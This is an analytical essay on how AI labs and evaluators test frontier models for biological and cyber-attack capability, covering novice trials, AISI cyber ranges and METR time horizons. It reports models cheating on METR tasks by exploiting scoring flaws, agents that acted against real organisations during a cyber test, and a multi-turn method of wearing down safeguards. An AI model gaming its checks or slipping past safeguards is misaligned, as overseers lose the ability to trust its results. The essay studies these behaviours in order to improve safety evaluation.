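Experts write troubleshooting questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Participants in the trial had to supply those details themselves, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, possibly because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

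The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, and its requests were correct about as often. An expert might have spotted the models' mistakes and asked again, but a novice who does not recognise a mistake cannot give the model that feedback.

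Anthropic saw the same pattern with a much newer model. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and readily revise them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more errors, while others carried the errors forward. The model's benefit therefore depends partly on what the user already knows, and a test of the model alone cannot show how much.

A user can also get past a model's safeguards over several messages, by asking for a little more each time in questions that may each look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) discusses this problem in its advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message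 well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

According to Business Standard, Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user. The simulated user responds to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply.

This is a sensible rule for safeguards, since an attacker may need only one bad reply, but it makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation of five replies would fail 5% of the time and one of 20 replies 18% of the time. Developers would have to report the length to make their scores comparable. The method also seems a poor substitute for a trial with novices. An AI model playing a beginner may notice and describe problems that a real beginner would miss, and it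 does no laboratory work that would reveal its mistakes.

### Known and novel weapons in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic judges in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. In the detailed chapter, it writes only that the capabilities "may cross" the threshold and that, as a precaution, it treats the model as having crossed it. The automated evidence comes from the VCT, the two planning tasks and the DNA test that Anthropic intends to drop.

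None of the tests Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 puts novices in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that scores on questions and plans can overstate how much a novice gains, so the CB-1 finding may be a false alarm. A false alarm would be tolerable if the safeguards blocked little legitimate work. Anthropic lets biomedical research organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos version of its models, which reduces the amount of legitimate work blocked but does not eliminate the problem.

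Once a developer treats a model as capable, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the same change in arguments about autonomous AI systems, from showing that a model cannot do something dangerous to showing that countermeasures would stop it. In biology, the safeguards include real-time filters, checks on who receives exemptions and protection against theft of the model.

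CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a much more capable actor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August update to this threshold. Under the definition in the September card, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whose absence now holds back a well-resourced team. In April, Anthropic had described the threshold in terms of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so a finding that a model has not reached CB-2 means something slightly different before and after the change.

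The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from experts who work with the model and then rate it. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. This wide spread suggests that the ratings depend heavily on the rater or the scenario. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

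A planning exercise came closer to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, a harmless substitute for weapons work. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

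This result seems more concerning than the negative finding on CB-2 suggests, because in this scenario the generalists made up for most of their lack of expertise. But there were only five teams, and the specialists were not world leaders. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task impossible without the model, but such beliefs are weak evidence. In the laboratory trial, people without AI models became more convinced over the eight weeks that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced that they did.

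Anthropic repeated the approach for Mythos 5.2 in November with different scenarios, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a blogger's review, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

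The review agrees with that conclusion but objects that Anthropic has not stated what higher number would have changed it. Righetti had asked for agreement on such a threshold in advance, though he recognised that this would be hard. For his own proposed trial, he left open whether drastic action would be justified if 5% of novices succeeded, or only if 50% did.

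## Cyber attack tests, from single puzzles to simulated networks

Evaluators can test cyber attacks more directly than biological ones because they can build a small computer network and let a model attack it from start to finish without harming anyone. The severity of the test depends mainly on the target, and above all on whether anyone is defending it.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The mildest common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. An evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short tasks of this kind, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 70-task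 subset, which ranges from 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to eight for experts with more than ten years of security experience.

Puzzles are easy to grade because the model either produces the flag or does not. But the model also starts with information that a real attacker lacks, namely that there is a flaw to find and that it leads to the flag.

Tests on known vulnerabilities use real software flaws that developers have already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed version, the fix and a short description, and has to build a working attack. It does not have to discover the flaw, which is often the hard part.

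Old flaws are also likely to appear in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one by its catalogue number and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated and built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is more alarming than exploiting the known flaws it was assigned.

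### Why a solved puzzle says little about an attack

An attack on a company involves many steps across many machines. The attacker has to decide where to go next, apply what it learned on one machine to others and recover from mistakes. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised puzzles as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use.

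In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a competition between AI and human teams. The company reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) that the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy puzzles and matched 403 human teams on one-step problems, but humans did far better on the final multi-step problems.

Models have improved greatly since then, but they still do better on short tasks than on long ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network attack tasks and 85% on short tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but only 27% on scenarios that required a whole attack.

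Short tasks can rank models wrongly. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. But in a simulated 32-step attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence for comparing models because it has only a few of them.

Puzzles are therefore useful mainly as rule-out tests.

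### Saturation

By mid-2026, the strongest models solved most of the public puzzles. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in puzzle success rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, and a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a widely used set. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

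Slater sells AI-driven attack testing, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about its own tests. In September it retired its internal capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, a test on known vulnerabilities, because models had saturated both.

AISI's private suite remained difficult for a little longer. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

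AISI also uses the suite to estimate how quickly models are improving. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It uses each model's success rates to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

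In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

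AISI deliberately keeps that limit low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, because without it models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The trend therefore describes models with a small token budget on tasks with no defenders, and AISI does not claim to know how the trend translates to defended systems.

### The Last Ones

AISI builds cyber ranges to test whole attacks. Its best known, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so that a model can get credit for part of the attack.

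In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would have a lead this large by chance about 18% of the time.

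Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was almost no evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI warns of a similar ambiguity in The Last Ones, where a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

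The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. The model started with access to the network, and the builders had arranged a chain of weaknesses for it to follow. The range had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the test did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

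That reading seems right, and the result is still worrying because small companies with poor security are common. It would be a false alarm only if somebody took it as evidence about a bank or a defence ministry.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. AISI spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

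AISI's hardened cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate systems, network management and research. A model has to obtain an administrator's credential for the research zone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI did not build in a route to this goal or give the models any hints. AISI also installed automated protection on the machines.

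Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be about 78%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12 (0.78¹²). Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

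Leaving out a planted route makes a range more realistic but failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Once one model succeeds, it is clear that a way in exists, so other models' failures are evidence of their limits.

The result is limited because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they started closer to the goal than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well with the simulation software. The next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI gave the models no internet access during the runs. Its *Incident Report* shows the value of this precaution, as it describes agents that had acted against real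 organisations during a cyber test in July.

Unlike a real company's network, the test network had no careless employees or neglected old systems, which probably made it harder to attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, because no person or AI system responded to the attack.

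### Defenders who respond

When a test range has a defender, each extra try increases the model's risk of being caught. Suppose a model can carry out every step of a 32-step attack, but each action has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who shuts it out at once. It would finish 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it needed two tries at every step, it would take 64 actions and finish 4% of the time. On an undefended range, retrying only uses more tokens, so a larger run budget nearly always helps.

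The calculation assumes that the chances of detection are independent and that the defender reacts instantly. Real defenders may miss a whole attack or take days to act, so the model's speed matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. A security team that needed a day to respond would have been too late to stop the first run but in time to stop the second, although both count equally as successes on an undefended range.

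The ability to avoid detection may also be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra did better on everything else. The suite has only 22 tasks, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, tests on undefended ranges overstate how much more dangerous each new model is to a well-run company.

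Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of a defender by having Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two of the networks, they counted how many hidden flags the attacker captured in an hour.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine, or one controlling them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
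| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

They also used two larger exercises from a company that supplies cyber ranges to governments and armed forces. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI agent did. In a corporate scenario, the defender cut the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier pace.

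According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. This range excludes defenders placed on a single machine, against which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. These defenders barely made a difference on the larger network.

The complete defeats are less impressive than they look because the defender knew the whole network and had administrative passwords. In the two larger exercises, it also started 30 minutes before the attacker. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which reuses both exercises, notes that the company network had weaknesses such as reused passwords, which a defender could start fixing before the attack began.

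On the six-machine network, a single defender with full control of the network secured all the machines within three minutes. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defender therefore seems to have won mostly by making the network harder to enter, which AISI could do in advance on a range without defenders. So the experiment does not separate the effect of a more secure target from the effect of a defender who notices the attacker and reacts.

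On the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attack by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would be unable to operate while the defence lasted. A fair test would have to count lost service against the defenders, or at least require them to keep the network usable.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, argue that ranges with AI defenders will not saturate, because better models improve both sides. This may well be true, but it is a problem for capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do to real targets. The score only measures one model relative to another, so if attackers and defenders improve together, the attacker's success rate can stay at 30% for years while the model becomes able to break into almost any network with an ordinary security team.

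An evaluator could avoid this by testing every model against the same defender, chosen to resemble a typical security team. The range would still saturate eventually, like any other fixed test, but until then a rising score would mean that models were becoming more dangerous. Scores would still depend heavily on the choice of defender. In the company scenario, a smaller defending model locked itself out and failed to change the passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

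AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Eight months later, its hardest range, Zero Energy, had automated protection but still had nobody responding to attacks.

### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's policy has two capability thresholds for cyber attacks, "High" and "Critical". In the 2025 version, a model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

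The "Critical" threshold also needed harder tests than "High", which OpenAI had assessed with puzzles and known vulnerabilities. OpenAI first treated a released model as "High" in February 2026, and by September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical".

The perfect score on ExploitBench contributed little to that conclusion because of the doubts about training data. The two unreported flaws that Astra found in the newer set are better evidence. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

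Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, again without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in mobile devices. However, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened". Irregular switched off the browser's content sandbox in its test, so its browser attack was incomplete, while OpenAI reported a complete one. Irregular's difficulty levels are also unreliable. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally badly at every level below "Elite". The failures at the top level are therefore less reassuring than the label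 suggests.

OpenAI's published evidence only partly supports the first condition, because it covers a few important products and the condition requires "many" hardened systems. The second condition describes something closer to Zero Energy, where the models received only a goal and had to invent techniques. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI considered the models' behaviour there to support OpenAI's assessment of both Astra models. But that evidence came three months after OpenAI's decision, from a network that nobody was defending.

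OpenAI could reasonably choose the stricter label without conclusive evidence, since waiting for it would have meant developing Astra further with weaker safeguards. The choice also had a drawback for network defenders, because OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

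## METR's time horizon and the shortage of long tasks

AISI's trend for cyber attacks follows a method that METR developed to measure how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, covers more than cyber tasks. METR counts task length in human working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering. They matter for dangerous capabilities because some threat models require an AI to complete long projects without help. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead. It then asked whether a model that capable could improve itself, or copy itself and operate outside human control.

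METR's 2024 draft protocol for autonomy tests combined tasks of varying difficulty with guidance on elicitation, including how to tell a real lack of ability from a spurious failure, such as one caused by a broken tool. In 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which reduced the results to a single number that people could compare across models and years.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first has skilled people attempt each task and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to many hours of work. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to *METR Time Horizons*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

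Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% where (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 50% and 80% points determine the curve.

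METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.84. For a 40-hour task, (40/16)^0.84 is about 2.16, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.16), or about 32%.

METR would not rely on the 32% figure for a 40-hour task, because it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Its task set included only five tasks that take 16 hours or longer. The figure therefore comes almost entirely from performance on shorter tasks and the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve. It is also sensitive to errors in the 50% point. With the 80% point fixed at 3.1 hours, the chance of success on a 40-hour task would be 16% if the 50% point were 10 hours and 46% if it were 30 hours.

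A model's results do not always follow the fitted curve, even at task lengths that METR can test. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. But a commenter in the online discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* notes that the model solved only a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it averages over this difference. Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The commenter asks whether fixing a few failures on tasks of under a minute would have made the 80% horizon much longer.

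### How the long tasks ran out

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat on them.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on humans | 6 | 5 |
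| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but it timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. If those estimates were all double the true lengths, a time horizon in that range would also be roughly double what it should be.

The change of tasks also altered the trend. METR produced doubling times of 109 and 89 days for the same period and largely the same models. At those rates, the horizon grows about tenfold and seventeenfold in a year, respectively. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that it needs to define more carefully which tasks the measure is meant to represent.

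The assumed doubling time matters when METR projects a trend forward, as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's horizon was just under three hours. After six months, it would reach about 5.5 hours at the seven-month doubling time METR found for the period since 2019, or about 12 hours at an 89-day doubling time. An evaluator who compared each figure with a threat model might well reach different conclusions.

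The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty only briefly. For Opus 4.5, they lowered the upper end of the range from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range as 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end was more than five times the estimate. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

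By then the set was close to saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks in the set that were estimated to be longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR now needs much longer ones, which are expensive to make. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere for skilled research work, one person's attempt at a one-month task of 167 hours would cost about $25,000. METR would need several people to attempt each task, and some of them would fail. Models also use more tokens per run on longer tasks.

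A small set of tasks can also favour models with particular skills. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original set had few tasks lasting one to four hours, and that many of these were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at long projects in general. A larger and more varied set makes this harder but not impossible.

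### When a model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 raised another difficulty because the model cheated on some tasks. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the intended work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment.

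The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. METR did not regard these figures as robust. Two of the three are also far above 16 hours, and METR's tasks provide little information beyond that point.

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding it would leave a set of tasks that is too easy if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard.

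For a dangerous-capability test, 11.3 hours seems the best of the three figures, since it keeps the score a lower bound on what the model can do without cheating. But it is a poor basis for reassurance, because finding a flaw in a scoring program can take real skill that is relevant to cyber attacks, even when it has no bearing on the task METR set. Evaluators would do better to report the cheating separately than to convert it into hours.

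### Tidy tasks, slow testers and the 50% bar

Critics have argued since well before the GPT-5.6 Sol result that time horizons overstate what models can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unlike real work, citing METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

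These omissions would matter in an attack on a defended network, where one mistake can end the attempt. On most of METR's tasks, a model that makes a mistake can try something else. The time horizon therefore includes the helpful feedback a model gets from running and correcting its own code, but leaves out the reactions of other people.

METR replies in part that it published these limits itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also compared tidier tasks with messier ones, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This supports the trend more than the absolute figures. But even the messier tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring, so the comparison could not cover the work that worries Witkin most.

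The results also depend on whom METR times. Witkin complains that METR used a small and biased sample of its peers. An expert who knows a particular field or codebase may be much faster than a capable programmer who is new to it, perhaps by a factor of ten. If every human time were ten times too long, Mythos Preview's time horizon would fall from 16 hours to 1.6. The doubling time would stay the same, because dividing every task length by ten doesn't change the trend's slope. It would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible now that METR estimates the lengths of most long tasks.

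A model's time horizon depends heavily on the type of task. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about a threat model that depends on a different skill, such as guiding laboratory work.

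Another complaint, made by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that success half the time is a low bar. Writing after METR published its result for Mythos Preview, he said he would like to see figures for 95% or 99% reliability. The fitted curve puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 29 minutes for 95% reliability and four minutes for 99%, compared with 16 hours for 50%. METR could hardly verify the 99% figure, because a few faulty tasks would account for most of the failures at that level.

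The success rate a test should require depends on the threat model. A company that lets a model run its payroll needs close to 99%. An attacker who can try again needs much less, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. But if the first failure alerts a defender or wastes materials that are hard to replace, the attacker needs a reliable model too. Marcus is therefore right that the 50% figure does not show dependable performance, but an unreliable model can still be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying.

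Marcus also disputes that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks, because it still fails many of them by an 80% standard. METR has more tasks around the 80% point of 3.1 hours, so that point is probably better measured than the 50% point. But using it would only postpone the problem, because at a doubling time of 89 days it would reach 16 hours in about seven months.

### The November 2026 update

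METR tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and the lack of judgement in its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. The update presents tests of publicly available models on abilities relevant to accelerating AI research. It came two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

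They added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take far longer than those in the earlier set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

One of the judgement tasks was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the AI-designed evaluations and considered none of them useful. This failure is telling because designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, and automating AI research requires many such decisions. A human comparison would make the result more informative, since a busy research team probably also rejects most of the designs people suggest.

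Models have still improved at evaluation design. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would want to use. Verbal grades like these cannot be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

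In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had used a similar task before. METR (2026) included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it ran on Opus 5.5 during 10 business days of pre-release access. Because nobody can check an argument's quality automatically, the result depends on whose ratings serve as the standard.

A gap between coding and judgement is to be expected, given how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the result at once, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success may take months to become clear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks but said much more work was needed.

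The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they also make it rely more on estimates of how long tasks take humans. This tradeoff seems reasonable, because an uncertain estimate for a task that models fail is more useful than an exact time for one that every model solves.

### Company data from real work

Developers can also measure how models perform on the tasks their own researchers assign. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates ability in real work. Models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and models at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

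Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI ability, not from direct METR measurements, using the rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the 80% time horizon. Extending that rule to stronger models could therefore account for part of the gap, but the error would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. A tenfold difference between generalist and expert working times would not be enough by itself either. Naam seems right that models perform far worse on real research work than the benchmark would suggest.

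His claim that ability in real work is also growing much more slowly is less well supported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. For a rough estimate, the two groups can be treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the March figures then crosses 50% success at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses it at about 2.2 hours, a doubling roughly every five months. The same curves cross 80% success at about 13 and 16 minutes, which is hardly any growth.

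Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows that the same results can contain both slow and fast growth. Agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks, while failures on short ones seem to have persisted. Naam's conclusion depends on the 80% threshold, which is probably the right one for a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking it.

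Success rates also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers may assign harder kinds of tasks as the agents improve, which would lower the average success rate and hide some of the progress.

The time horizon also understates ability on some tasks. The METR staff member who counted the long software tasks points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Each would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. The results were imperfect, but both projects had very precise specifications, so the agents could check their work as they went.

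Some threat models are more like the compiler than like a researcher's daily work. For example, a model looking for a flaw in a program gets a clear signal when its attack succeeds. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures may understate the risk from threats of this kind, but they are probably a better guide to the automation of AI research than METR's original tasks.

### Measuring in dollars instead of hours

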